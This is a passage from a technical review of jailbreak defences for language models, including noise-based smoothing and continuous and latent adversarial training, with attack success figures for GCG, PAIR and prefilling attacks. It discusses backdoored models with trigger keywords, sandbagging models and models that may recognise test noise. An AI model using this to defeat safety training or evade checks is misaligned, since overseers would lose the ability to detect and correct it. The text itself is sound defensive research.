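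If users chose among those 26 wordings with equal probability, the riskiest one alone would contribute 1.5 × 10⁻³/26, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵, to the overall probability of harm. That is more than ten million times the risk of the original wording. Ranking prompts by how often people write them would therefore miss most of the danger, while ranking them by risk alone would favour wordings that nobody uses. When replies are random, the closest equivalent of the design point is the prompt and harmful reply with the highest joint probability, p(x) × p(y|x). That pair would still be one of a vast number of similar pairs, as in the 20-token example.

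## Gaussian noise on embeddings and activations

Cheng and colleagues call the usual Gaussian assumptions "ill-defined for token inputs", but a defender can add the noise to the embeddings instead and take a vote over many noisy copies. With everything after the embedding lookup as the base classifier, the certified radius R of Cohen and colleagues applies unchanged, so moving the embeddings by less than R cannot alter the vote. But an attacker changes tokens, so the defender still has to convert R into a number of tokens.

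### From a radius to a number of tokens

Join the embeddings of a text into one long vector. Swapping one token changes only that token's part of the vector, by a distance of at most D. By Pythagoras' theorem, r swaps at different positions move the whole vector by at most

√(D² + D² + … + D²) = D√r.

The certificate covers all of them if D√r is less than R, which means

r < (R/D)².

When σ = 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies get the same answer, the radius R is 1.16. If D is 0.4, (R/D)² is 8.41 and the certificate covers any eight swaps. If D is 1.2, (R/D)² is 0.93 and the certificate doesn't cover even one swap of that length.

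Only the ratio of R to D matters. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing by ten in the first layer leaves the model's behavior unchanged but makes D ten times larger, so the noise must also be ten times larger to keep the same ratio.

D also depends on what the attacker may do. If the attacker can substitute any word, D is the largest distance between any two embeddings in the vocabulary. A defender can get a smaller D by considering only synonyms with nearby embeddings, but this requires a synonym table again, and the objections to it still apply. Insertions are harder to certify because they shift every later token. With D = 0.4, changing 40 positions can move the vector by 2.5, more than twice the radius. This is why Zhang and colleagues shuffled the text before adding Gaussian noise to certify insertions.

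More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the tokens harder to identify. With 99% agreement, R is 2.33σ, so certifying one swap of length D requires σ to be at least 0.43D. At that minimum, a token's noisy vector is closer to the replacement's embedding than to the original with probability Φ(−D/2σ), or about 12%. If tens of thousands of other tokens lie at similar distances, one of them will usually be closer to the noisy vector than the original is. The classifier then has to rely on the text as a whole, much as it does when most words are masked.

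### Noise at a later layer

A defender can also add the noise to the activations at a hidden layer. The Gaussian certificate then covers changes to those activations, and the conversion needs one more step. Suppose the earlier layers can stretch a change in the embeddings by a factor of at most L (mathematicians call this number a Lipschitz constant). A radius R at the hidden layer then guarantees only R/L at the embeddings, and the condition becomes

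r < (R/(LD))².

With R = 1.16 and D = 0.4, the certificate covers one swap only if L is below 2.9. Bounds for successive layers multiply, so if each of ten layers can double a change, L = 1,024. The true stretch may be much smaller, but a proof needs an upper limit that holds for every allowed change. Running the model on one altered prompt measures how far the activations move only for that prompt.

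Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, present a theorem in which noise at extra layers increases the radius. Their method, RSMI, adds noise at three or four layers of a text classifier and masks some of the words that most affect its output. For noise levels σ₁ to σ_L, where L is now the number of noisy layers, the theorem gives the radius

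(1/(2σ₁)) × (1 + σ₂²) × … × (1 + σ_L²) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The theorem can't be right, because for a fixed vote the radius grows without limit as σ₁ shrinks to zero, so a classifier with almost no noise would get an almost unlimited guarantee. The standard formula, which the paper also quotes, has σ in the numerator, but a lemma in the proof inverts it. The factors of 1 + σ² are also wrong, because the proof treats each layer as if it were a Gaussian density. For a linear layer that multiplies its input x by a, averaging over noise leaves the output at ax and the stretch factor at a. With σ = 0.4 at three layers and 99% agreement, the theorem gives a radius of 7.8, compared with 0.93 from the standard formula for one noisy layer.

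If the defender adds noise to the embeddings and also at later layers, the standard radius for the embedding noise still holds, because the proof allows the base classifier to be randomized. The later noise affects the radius only by changing the share of votes each class receives.

RSMI seems to work in practice. On IMDB reviews, ordinary BERT averaged 11.3% accuracy against three word-substitution attacks. It averaged 50.1% with noise alone and 65.1% with noise and masking, while accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed above 90%. It is less clear how much of this gain is real robustness. When Moon and colleagues returned votes instead of averaged scores, accuracy against TextFooler rose from 56.4% to 77.2%, probably for the same reason as with SAFER.

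### RESTA

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, apply embedding noise to chat models. Their defence, RESTA (Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation), needs no judge because the copies vote on one token at a time:

1. The system makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds independent noise to the user's part of each. The developer's instructions and the chat formatting stay as they are.
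2. The model computes its top-scoring next token for every copy.
3. The most common choice becomes the next token of the reply, and the system appends it to all ten copies.
4. After 20 tokens the voting stops, and the model finishes the reply from the original prompt and those 20 tokens.

Stopping early saves computation. It relies on the tendency of chat models to continue as they began, so a reply that refuses in its first 20 tokens usually remains a refusal.

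Hase and colleagues tried four kinds of noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise can move an embedding in any direction. "Hard" directional noise only lengthens or shortens it, on the theory that an embedding's direction carries much of its meaning. "Soft" directional noise scales the noise in each coordinate by the embedding's value in that coordinate. Orthogonal noise moves the embedding only at right angles to itself.

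Useful values of σ range from 0.01 to 0.04 for ordinary noise and from 0.2 to 1.2 for hard directional noise, mostly because the two act in different numbers of dimensions. An embedding in Vicuna-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so ordinary noise has a typical length of σ√5,120, which is 0.7 to 2.9 for σ between 0.01 and 0.04. Hard directional noise acts along a single line, so its typical length is about σ.

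The tests used published attack prompts from the JailbreakBench collection, including GCG suffixes, PAIR rewrites and a random-search attack that combines a handwritten template with an optimized suffix. AlpacaEval measures how often a GPT-4o judge prefers a reply to a reference reply, and IFEval measures how often the model follows checkable instructions such as a word count.

| Attack on Vicuna-13B | Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
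|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 94% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| GCG | RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| GCG | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| PAIR | RESTA, σ = 0.4 | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| PAIR | RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| Random search | None | 96% | 61.5% | 47.0% |
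| Random search | SmoothLLM | 68% | 27.8% | 24.0% |
| Random search | RESTA, σ = 1.5 | 44% | 59.2% | 34.8% |

The GCG and PAIR rows use hard directional noise, and the random-search row uses soft directional noise. On Llama 2 7B, random search succeeded 69% of the time without a defence and never with RESTA. SmoothLLM and a version of RESTA with random character changes also stopped every attack there. On Vicuna, the character-change version let through 44% of GCG attacks, so the token vote alone doesn't explain RESTA's results.

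RESTA clearly preserves more of the model's ordinary ability than SmoothLLM, but at σ = 0.8 the model still follows a third fewer IFEval prompts than it does without RESTA.

Hase and colleagues call these measurements an initial proof of concept and offer no certificate, and RESTA as tested could hardly have one. With ten unanimous votes, the 95% lower confidence bound on p_A is only 0.74. Ordinary Gaussian noise would then give a radius of 0.65σ for one next token, which is less than a hundredth of the typical noise length at a single position. Hard directional noise gives no radius at all, because the noisy copies of a token lie on one line through the origin and those of a different token generally lie on another. The two sets of copies then have zero overlap, so the vote on one prompt puts no limit on the vote after a token is swapped.

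The attack prompts were also fixed in advance, and SmoothLLM too did well against fixed prompts until Chen and colleagues adapted their attack to it.

### Noise that weakens refusals

In RESTA, noise disrupts the attack more than the refusal. But Shahani and colleagues (2025) reported that adding Gaussian noise to language models' activations raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%, and that deeper safety tuning gave no protection.

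The second result is somewhat surprising. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) calls safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If noise worked only by disrupting a refusal's opening words, training that reaches further into the reply should help.

If the 27% is a relative increase, its effect depends on the starting rate, and a rate of 5% would rise only to 6.4%. An increase of 27 percentage points would be a serious failure of the safety training. Some refusals are also unstable without added noise. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Larsen gave four chat models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others. An experiment with activation noise therefore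 needs to compare repeated replies with and without the noise, or remove the randomness from sampling.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) removed sampling randomness by always choosing the top-scoring token. They studied looped models, which run the same block of layers several times for each token. In "carry" loops the prompt enters once and then remains only in the activations, while in "re-read" loops the model receives it again on every pass. They added noise to the loop's starting state at the last position of the prompt, with the noise vector α times as long as the state itself.

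Carry loops in the Ouro family gave intact answers up to α = 1. At α = 2, Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of the safety prompts, compared with 73% without noise. Only 12 of the 73 refusals that noise turned into other responses became answers that followed the harmful request, which suggests that the lower refusal rate overstates the loss of safety training. Another 24 answered a harmless misreading of the request, often with one word changed, and 25 began a chain of reasoning that never reached an answer. The versions of Ouro trained to reason refused more often at this noise level. At α = 4, every carry model produced broken text or fluent but off-topic text.

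Re-read loops were almost unaffected even at α = 50. This is less impressive given that they are trained from random starting states and that they read a noise-free copy of the prompt on each pass.

A falling refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of harm under noise. Across all the models, noise produced harmful compliance in at most 4% of answers to the safety prompts. Shahani and colleagues used a more relevant measure, harmful outputs. The two results may differ because the studies used different models and noise.

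### Estimating the nearest failing activation

The flat-boundary formula from image classifiers, d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), converts a failure rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ into a distance d to the nearest failure. Suppose noise at one layer makes a model answer one prompt harmfully 27% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.27) is −0.61, so the nearest failing activation would be 0.61σ away. If the activation has 4,096 numbers, the typical noise length is 64σ, about 100 times that distance. The formula applies to the failure rate for a single prompt, because an average over prompts can hide large differences between them.

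Adding noise at many layers creates another problem, because the network transforms noise from early layers nonlinearly before it reaches later ones. The total disturbance at a later layer is then no longer Gaussian with a known σ. Joining all the noise vectors into one gives a Gaussian vector again, but with 32 layers, 100 token positions and 4,096 numbers per activation, it has about 13 million dimensions. A design point exists in this space if any pattern of noise causes a failure, but it is a set of simultaneous changes at every layer and position, which nobody could make by editing a prompt. The failure boundary also depends on the combined effect of dozens of nonlinear layers, so there is little reason to expect it to be flat.

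The Ouro results show that the boundary can be far from flat even when noise is added at a single place. If the boundary were flat, Gaussian noise of any strength would push an activation on the safe side across it less than half of the time. This would hold for every prompt, and so for the average. But the refusal rate fell from 73% to 25%, so at least 66% of the noisy answers to previously refused prompts were no longer refusals. The likely reason is that strong noise drowns out the prompt whatever the noise's direction, so the total length of the noise matters more than its component along any one line. This is closer to the ball-shaped boundary from image smoothing, for which the flat formula greatly underestimates the distance to the nearest failure.

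### Models that recognize the noise

Using noise to learn about ordinary behaviour also assumes that the model treats noisy activations like any others. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They showed eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters a prompt containing two sentences, perturbed the activations of one sentence at every layer, and asked which sentence had been perturbed. They used either Gaussian noise or dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero. When the perturbation was strong enough, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most were always right.

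With the same noise, the models still answered simple questions, such as which sentence was about animals, with over 95% accuracy. This suggests that the noise wasn't just drawing them to the disturbed sentence whatever the question. For most models, the effect also wasn't explained by the disturbed sentence seeming less probable. When only one sentence was present and it was undisturbed, every model reported a disturbance at most 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise in the usable range, most models reported the disturbance at least 95.9% of the time.

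Naming the disturbance was much harder. Qwen3-32B chose "noise" over "dropout" in 4.4% of trials with the weakest noise and 14.5% with the strongest, because it nearly always preferred "dropout". When the options were "jitter" and "masking", it identified the strongest noise 86.7% of the time. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B named both disturbances more accurately as the disturbances got stronger.

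The usable noise levels also varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B answered the simple questions reliably only up to σ = 0.010, while Qwen3-32B did so up to 0.22. It is therefore hard to judge the strength of the noise from σ without knowing the size of the activations, so Olszowiec and colleagues' relative scale is useful.

This affects inferences about the model without noise, but not a smoothing certificate, which doesn't depend on why the model answers as it does. If a model became more cautious whenever it detected noise, its failure rate under noise would fall, and the flat-boundary formula would overestimate the distance to the nearest failure. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) tests for deliberate underperformance by adding Gaussian noise to the weights, which can considerably improve the performance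 of models instructed or trained to do badly. A model that recognized the test might be able to defeat it. So far this is only a possibility, since Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed activations rather than weights, and tested whether models could report the noise, not whether they would change their behaviour in response.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Latent reasoning models offer a more natural place for continuous noise. An ordinary reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps as text, while a latent reasoning model passes forward a few vectors, typically around ten, before it answers. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight latent reasoning models, five for text and three for images and text. They searched for the input changes that did the most damage without changing the correct answer, and did not add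 Gaussian noise to the vectors.

For text, they used GCG to find a prefix of three or five tokens that would make the model get a math problem wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, five tokens cut the accuracy of the latent model CODI from 56.0% to 3.9%. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, the model CODI was built from, fell from 40.7% to 25.3% when it reasoned in text. Prefixes containing numbers were especially harmful. When numbers were excluded from the search, CODI's accuracy fell only to 26.0%.

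The failure lies only partly in the latent vectors. When Chen, Li and colleagues gave CODI the original questions with latent vectors from the attacked ones, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 33.0%. Attacked questions with the original latent vectors gave 25.7%, so restoring the vectors repaired less than half of the damage. Another text model, RoT, scored 24.3% with its own vectors and 23.7% with vectors from attacked questions. In the image models, the latent vectors hardly mattered. LVR scored 72% on a visual search test even when zeros replaced its latent vectors, yet an almost invisible change to the images reduced its accuracy to 0.3%. A Gaussian model of those vectors would have found no failure nearby, because LVR's answer was largely determined before the vectors were used.

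The image tests also compare random changes with chosen ones of the same maximum size. LVR answered 64% of the questions correctly under every one of the 50 random changes to each image.

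## Training against worst-case perturbations of embeddings and hidden layers

Random noise rarely points in the direction in which a model is weakest. Adversarial training searches for that direction deliberately, then trains the model to behave well there. Write f for the part of the model before the attacked layer, g for the part after it and θ for the model's weights. For inputs x with desired outputs y, the training objective is

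min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the desired one. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation δ, no longer than ε, that increases the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation, and training alternates between the two. Researchers call the method continuous adversarial training when f is just the embedding lookup, and latent adversarial training (LAT) when f includes hidden layers.

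### The cost of the search

The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent, as Ford and colleagues did on images. After each gradient step, the search scales δ back to length ε if δ is longer than that. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient for every coordinate at every token position, so a few steps are often enough. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) used eight steps, which took about two thirds of the computation in LAT.

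The jailbreak program GCG also computes a gradient, but a gradient only predicts the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore has to run the model on many candidate swaps to find one that works, and it often repeats this for hundreds of rounds. A defence called R2D2 trains models on suffixes found this way. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) calculated that R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through Llama 2 7B as ordinary refusal training, while their version of LAT needed nine times as many. The difference in GPU hours was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many as LAT, probably because a GPU can process many candidates in parallel. For classifiers rather than chat models, He and colleagues put R2D2's computation per training step at 22 times that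 of LAT with an 8-billion-parameter model and five to six times with two smaller ones.

### A worst case without probabilities

The constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ε limits the search to a ball around the clean embedding or activation and treats every point in the ball equally. The search therefore returns the most damaging point in the ball, which may not be the most probable failing point under a given distribution.

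Suppose the nearest failure lies at distance 2 and the loss keeps rising beyond it. With ε = 3, the search returns a point on the edge of the ball, at distance 3. Under a standard normal distribution centred on the clean activation, the density at that point is e^(−2.5), or about 8%, of the density at the nearest failure. With ε = 1, the search finds no failure. Finding the design point would require enlarging the ball gradually until the first failure appeared, and the answer would still depend on assuming equal spread in every direction.

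Adversarial training requires examples the model can learn from, and a point deep in the failure region may be more useful for this than one on its edge, so finding the design point isn't necessary. Random perturbations would almost never reach the failure at distance 2, because a random vector of length 3 in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.05 along any particular direction.

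Unlike randomized smoothing, adversarial training comes with no guarantee, because the gradient search can miss the worst perturbation.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training for chat models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). For a harmful request x, let y⁻ be a harmful reply and y⁺ a safe one, and write e(x) for the request's embeddings. The attack looks for the perturbation δ* that makes the harmful reply most probable, with a limit of ε on the change to each token's embedding. Their CAT algorithm then minimizes

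−α × average of log [ p(y⁺ | e(x) + δ*) / p(y⁻ | e(x) + δ*) ] − average of log p(answer | question).

The first average, weighted by α, covers harmful requests and trains the model to make the safe reply more probable than the harmful one under attack. The second covers unperturbed ordinary questions. Without it, the model could do well on the training objective by refusing everything.

CAPO, a second algorithm from the same paper, doesn't need the ordinary questions. It measures how much training has changed the log-probability of the safe reply relative to that of the harmful one, and penalizes the squared difference between this change and a fixed target. Overshooting the target is penalized as much as falling short by the same amount, which discourages large drift from the model's original behaviour.

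Embedding perturbations stay close to the original request, whereas an attack like PAIR may rewrite it completely. *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) therefore trains against both continuous perturbations and token-space attacks, including paraphrased requests. Its running time is similar to that of CAT and CAPO.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, left the attacks alone and changed how training averages their losses. Their method, WARDEN, gives each training example i a weight proportional to

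exp(Lᵢ/τ),

where Lᵢ is its loss under attack. This is exponential tilting again, with the loss as the score, but it tilts the distribution of training examples instead of the distribution of prompts. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the last gets 71% of the weight at τ = 1 and 29% at τ = 10, compared with 25% in an ordinary average. The formula comes from minimizing the loss under the worst reweighting of the examples within a given KL divergence of equal weights.

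WARDEN's effect depends heavily on the choice of τ. For CAPO on Mistral 7B, the average attack success rate was 44.1% without WARDEN. With WARDEN, it was 53.6% when one parameter in τ stayed fixed, 36.9% when the model learned that parameter along with its weights, and 20.6% when the program solved for the best value at every step.

The table shows results for three models. The average covers direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. The last column is the score on 40 simple, harmless queries. WARDEN solved for τ at every step in the CAT and CAPO rows and learned it in the MixAT rows.

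| Model | Training | Average attack success | GCG success | Harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 85.6% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 7.5% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 22.5% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO with WARDEN | 12.1% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 1.3% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT with WARDEN | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 85% | 87.5% | 100% |
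| Mistral 7B | CAT | 10% | 32.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT with WARDEN | 5.8% | 17.5% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3% | 22.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT with WARDEN | 4.5% | 17.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 3.1% | 12.5% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT with WARDEN | 1.3% | 5% | 100% |

Continuous training helped greatly on Zephyr and Mistral, which had little safety training beforehand. On Llama 3, it made GCG more successful. That version of Llama 3 was retrained from public code, and the checkpoint that Xhonneux and colleagues released did much better, with a GCG success rate of 2.5%. Two runs of the same method can therefore differ by more than WARDEN's improvement over CAT. The samples are also small. With 40 requests, each successful GCG attack adds 2.5 percentage points to the success rate.

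WARDEN seems to reduce attack success in most cases, but the paper's claim that it maintains utility is wrong for CAPO on Zephyr, where the score on harmless queries fell by half.

### A theory of embedding perturbations

It isn't obvious why training on perturbed embeddings should protect a model against real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies this question in a linear transformer with one attention layer and no softmax, which is simple enough to solve. The prompt is a list of N worked examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each yᵢ is the same linear function of xᵢ, followed by a new x for which the model must predict y. An embedding matrix W first maps each x to a vector.

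During training, the adversary moves the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, it changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ, much as GCG appends a suffix. Fu and Wang proved that the expected squared error under this attack is at most a constant plus a term of order

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴).

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches its inputs along different perpendicular directions. A larger ε in training lowers the bound on the error from attacks on the examples, so training in one space provably helps in the other. As with certificates from embedding noise, only the size of ε relative to W matters, since multiplying both by ten leaves the bound unchanged.

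The result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose each x is a single number with variance 1, W multiplies it by σ, and the prompt contains many examples. The trained model then predicts the right answer multiplied by

σ²/(σ² + ε²).

For σ = 1, this is half the right answer at ε = 1 and a tenth of it at ε = 3. As ε grows, the model always predicts zero regardless of its examples, so changing them has no effect. The bound keeps improving because the constant covers the error of always predicting zero. A chat model that refuses every request is robust in the same way. The proof also covers a surrogate problem, in which training minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss rather than the loss itself.

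The bound does suggest a practical change, which is to make the embedding matrix's singular values more even. With ε = 1 and two singular values of 2, the fraction containing the singular values is 32/17, or about 1.9. With singular values of 3 and 1, which have the same average, it is 82/2, or 41. Fu and Wang therefore created ER-CAT by adding a penalty on the variance of these singular values to CAT. They tested it on six chat models with ε = 0.05. Win rate is the length-adjusted share of replies that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

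| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
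| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT has a better balance of safety and utility on Vicuna and Llama 2, but on Llama 3.1 it lowers win rate by 16 points and GCG success by only one. It's unclear how much of the difference between ER-CAT and CAT comes from the singular values. The CAT runs used α = 0.5 and the ER-CAT runs α = 0.1, so ER-CAT put a fifth of the weight on the harmful requests. That alone could explain why Vicuna kept more of its ability and became slightly easier to attack. Changing the weight of the singular-value penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 produced no consistent trend in either measure.

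CAT lowered Mistral's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8%, but in the WARDEN experiments an earlier version of Mistral lost less than one point on multiple-choice tests after CAT and still scored 100% on harmless queries. The training settings also differed, but a model can probably keep its knowledge and still write much worse replies, so multiple-choice scores are a poor check on how much adversarial training harms a model.

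### From embeddings to hidden layers

Adversarial training can only correct failures that the adversary finds, and some are nearly impossible to find by searching over inputs. For example, if a model behaves badly only when its prompt contains text with a particular SHA-256 hash, the model may still have a simple internal signal that the hash matches. An adversary that can edit activations could switch that signal on directly.

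Relaxed adversarial training, described in a 2019 post of that name by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, gives the adversary more freedom than a real attacker has. If a model behaves well on a larger set of internal states that includes every state a prompt can cause, it also behaves well on every prompt. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) credit that post along with others by Paul Christiano and Adam Jermyn. They also point out a drawback of the relaxation: some of the states the adversary uses correspond to no real input.

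Their version of LAT is untargeted, meaning the adversary only tries to make the correct output less likely. They clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch of training data to keep them plausible. They tested the method on trojans (also called backdoors), hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In each experiment, they trained a model on poisoned data to implant eight trojans. They then trained it further on clean data, without the triggers, using random perturbations, adversarial perturbations of the input, or LAT. For text models, they applied the input perturbations to the embeddings.

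LAT's advantage over input perturbations was larger on images than on text. Casper and colleagues compared the methods by the area under the curve of best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet, LAT improved this area by 68% more than input perturbations did, both for 18 new kinds of attack and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by natural features, the advantage was 1.5%. On a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, with LAT at layer 3 of 24, it was about 1%.

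The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues implanted the same eight trojans in Llama 2 7B in two experiments and attacked layer 4 of 32. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did with one set of training data, and worse with the other. In some configurations, all three methods strengthened a trojan. This is a serious problem for a defence against unknown failures, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether training has made the trojan stronger.

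### Giving the adversary a target

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a specific goal. For each harmful request they had a harmful reply y⁻ and a refusal y⁺, and the adversary minimized

−log P(y⁻ | x, δ) − log(1 − P(y⁺ | x, δ)).

The model then minimized the same expression with the two replies swapped, plus a term that preserved its behaviour on harmless requests. The adversary could perturb only the prompt's token positions, since perturbing the reply would interfere with the text the model was learning to produce. Attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, so the adversary perturbed four roughly evenly spaced layers (8, 16, 24 and 30 in the jailbreak experiments), with a separate limit on the length of δ at each.

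One experiment on Llama 3 8B compared ordinary refusal training with a version that added adversarial perturbations of both the embeddings and the hidden layers. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. AutoPrompt is an earlier method related to GCG.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
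|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. When the adversary only tried to prevent refusals and had no harmful reply to aim for, the trained model was about as robust against some attacks but much less robust against prefilling and GCG. The Llama 3 comparison adds embedding and latent attacks together, so it can't show how much the hidden layers contributed.

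The absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. With a different automatic judge, GCG's success rate on the original model was 59.6% instead of 19.7%, and PAIR's was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, though the ranking of the methods stayed similar. Manual testing also found jailbreaks that still worked, such as a request for dangerous instructions disguised as curiosity about 20th-century history.

### Backdoors and unlearning

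The backdoor experiments used five chat models that another group had trained to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues trained these models to prefer harmless replies, using direct preference optimization (DPO) either alone or with LAT. They did not include the keywords in this training. A reward model then scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. With the keyword "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" in the prompt, the score was −10.1 before training, −4.3 after DPO and 2.5 after DPO with LAT. Without the keyword, the LAT model scored 4.0. The weakest result was for "ILoveAppleJuice", where LAT raised the score from −4.3 to 0.0, well below the model's 3.9 without the keyword.

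These results are much better than those of untargeted LAT. They also contrast with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT solves the problem raised in that paper seems too strong. Their method didn't need the keyword, but it needed a rough idea of what the backdoor made the model do, which the harmful replies in the training data supplied. A developer who expected harmful answers would have no examples of the relevant behavior if the backdoor instead inserted subtle errors into code.

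Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching the model to withhold it. In latent adversarial training (LAT) for unlearning, an adversary perturbs activations to bring the knowledge back, and the model is trained to lack it even under those perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues first tested this by removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B. When the prompt contained a summary of the series, a measure of familiarity with the books was 0.575 for the original model, 0.116 after ordinary unlearning and 0.039 with LAT. MMLU accuracy for the same three models was 46.7%, 45.6% and 43.9%, so the more thorough removal reduced general ability somewhat.

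They also removed potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security from Zephyr 7B, then tried to restore it with at most 20 training steps on the same two examples from the removed material. With one unlearning method, accuracy on the biology questions rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it, compared with 62.5% for the original model. Across all the methods, this brief training closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without LAT and 59.9% with it.

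### Choosing the layer and the bound

He et al. compared training against perturbations of embeddings with training against perturbations of hidden layers (LAT), using classifiers that label film reviews. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG succeeded against 97% of reviews without a defence, 58% with R2D2, 8% with embedding perturbations and 2% with LAT. On Qwen 2.5 3B, it succeeded against 35% with embedding perturbations and 10% with LAT. Perturbing hidden layers was therefore clearly better on this task, though a classifier with two labels is a much easier case than a chat model.

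Their own method saves computation by training only a small correction to the activations at one layer. The correction worked better when it covered more tokens, because later layers can copy the effects of an attack from uncorrected positions. GCG's success rate was 61% when the correction covered only the last token of the text and 26% when it covered the last 20. A correction near the end of the model also did badly, which fits Casper and colleagues' finding that LAT worked best in relatively early layers.

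The bound ε is harder to choose because a ball of radius ε treats all directions alike, while activations vary far more along some directions than others. If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a perturbation of length 1 is 0.1 standard deviations in the first and 10 in the second. The adversary can then succeed by pushing the model into states nothing like its usual ones.

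Whitening the activations first avoids this, because a ball in whitened coordinates allows the same number of standard deviations in every direction. Casper and colleagues tried a simple version that scales each coordinate by its standard deviation, and found no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues used full whitening, based on the principal components of activations from Harry Potter text and generic rewrites of it. Unlearning was less thorough than with ordinary LAT (a familiarity of 0.119 versus 0.039 when the prompt contained a summary), but LAT no longer reduced MMLU accuracy. They also changed which weights the training could adjust, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of whitening.

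### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

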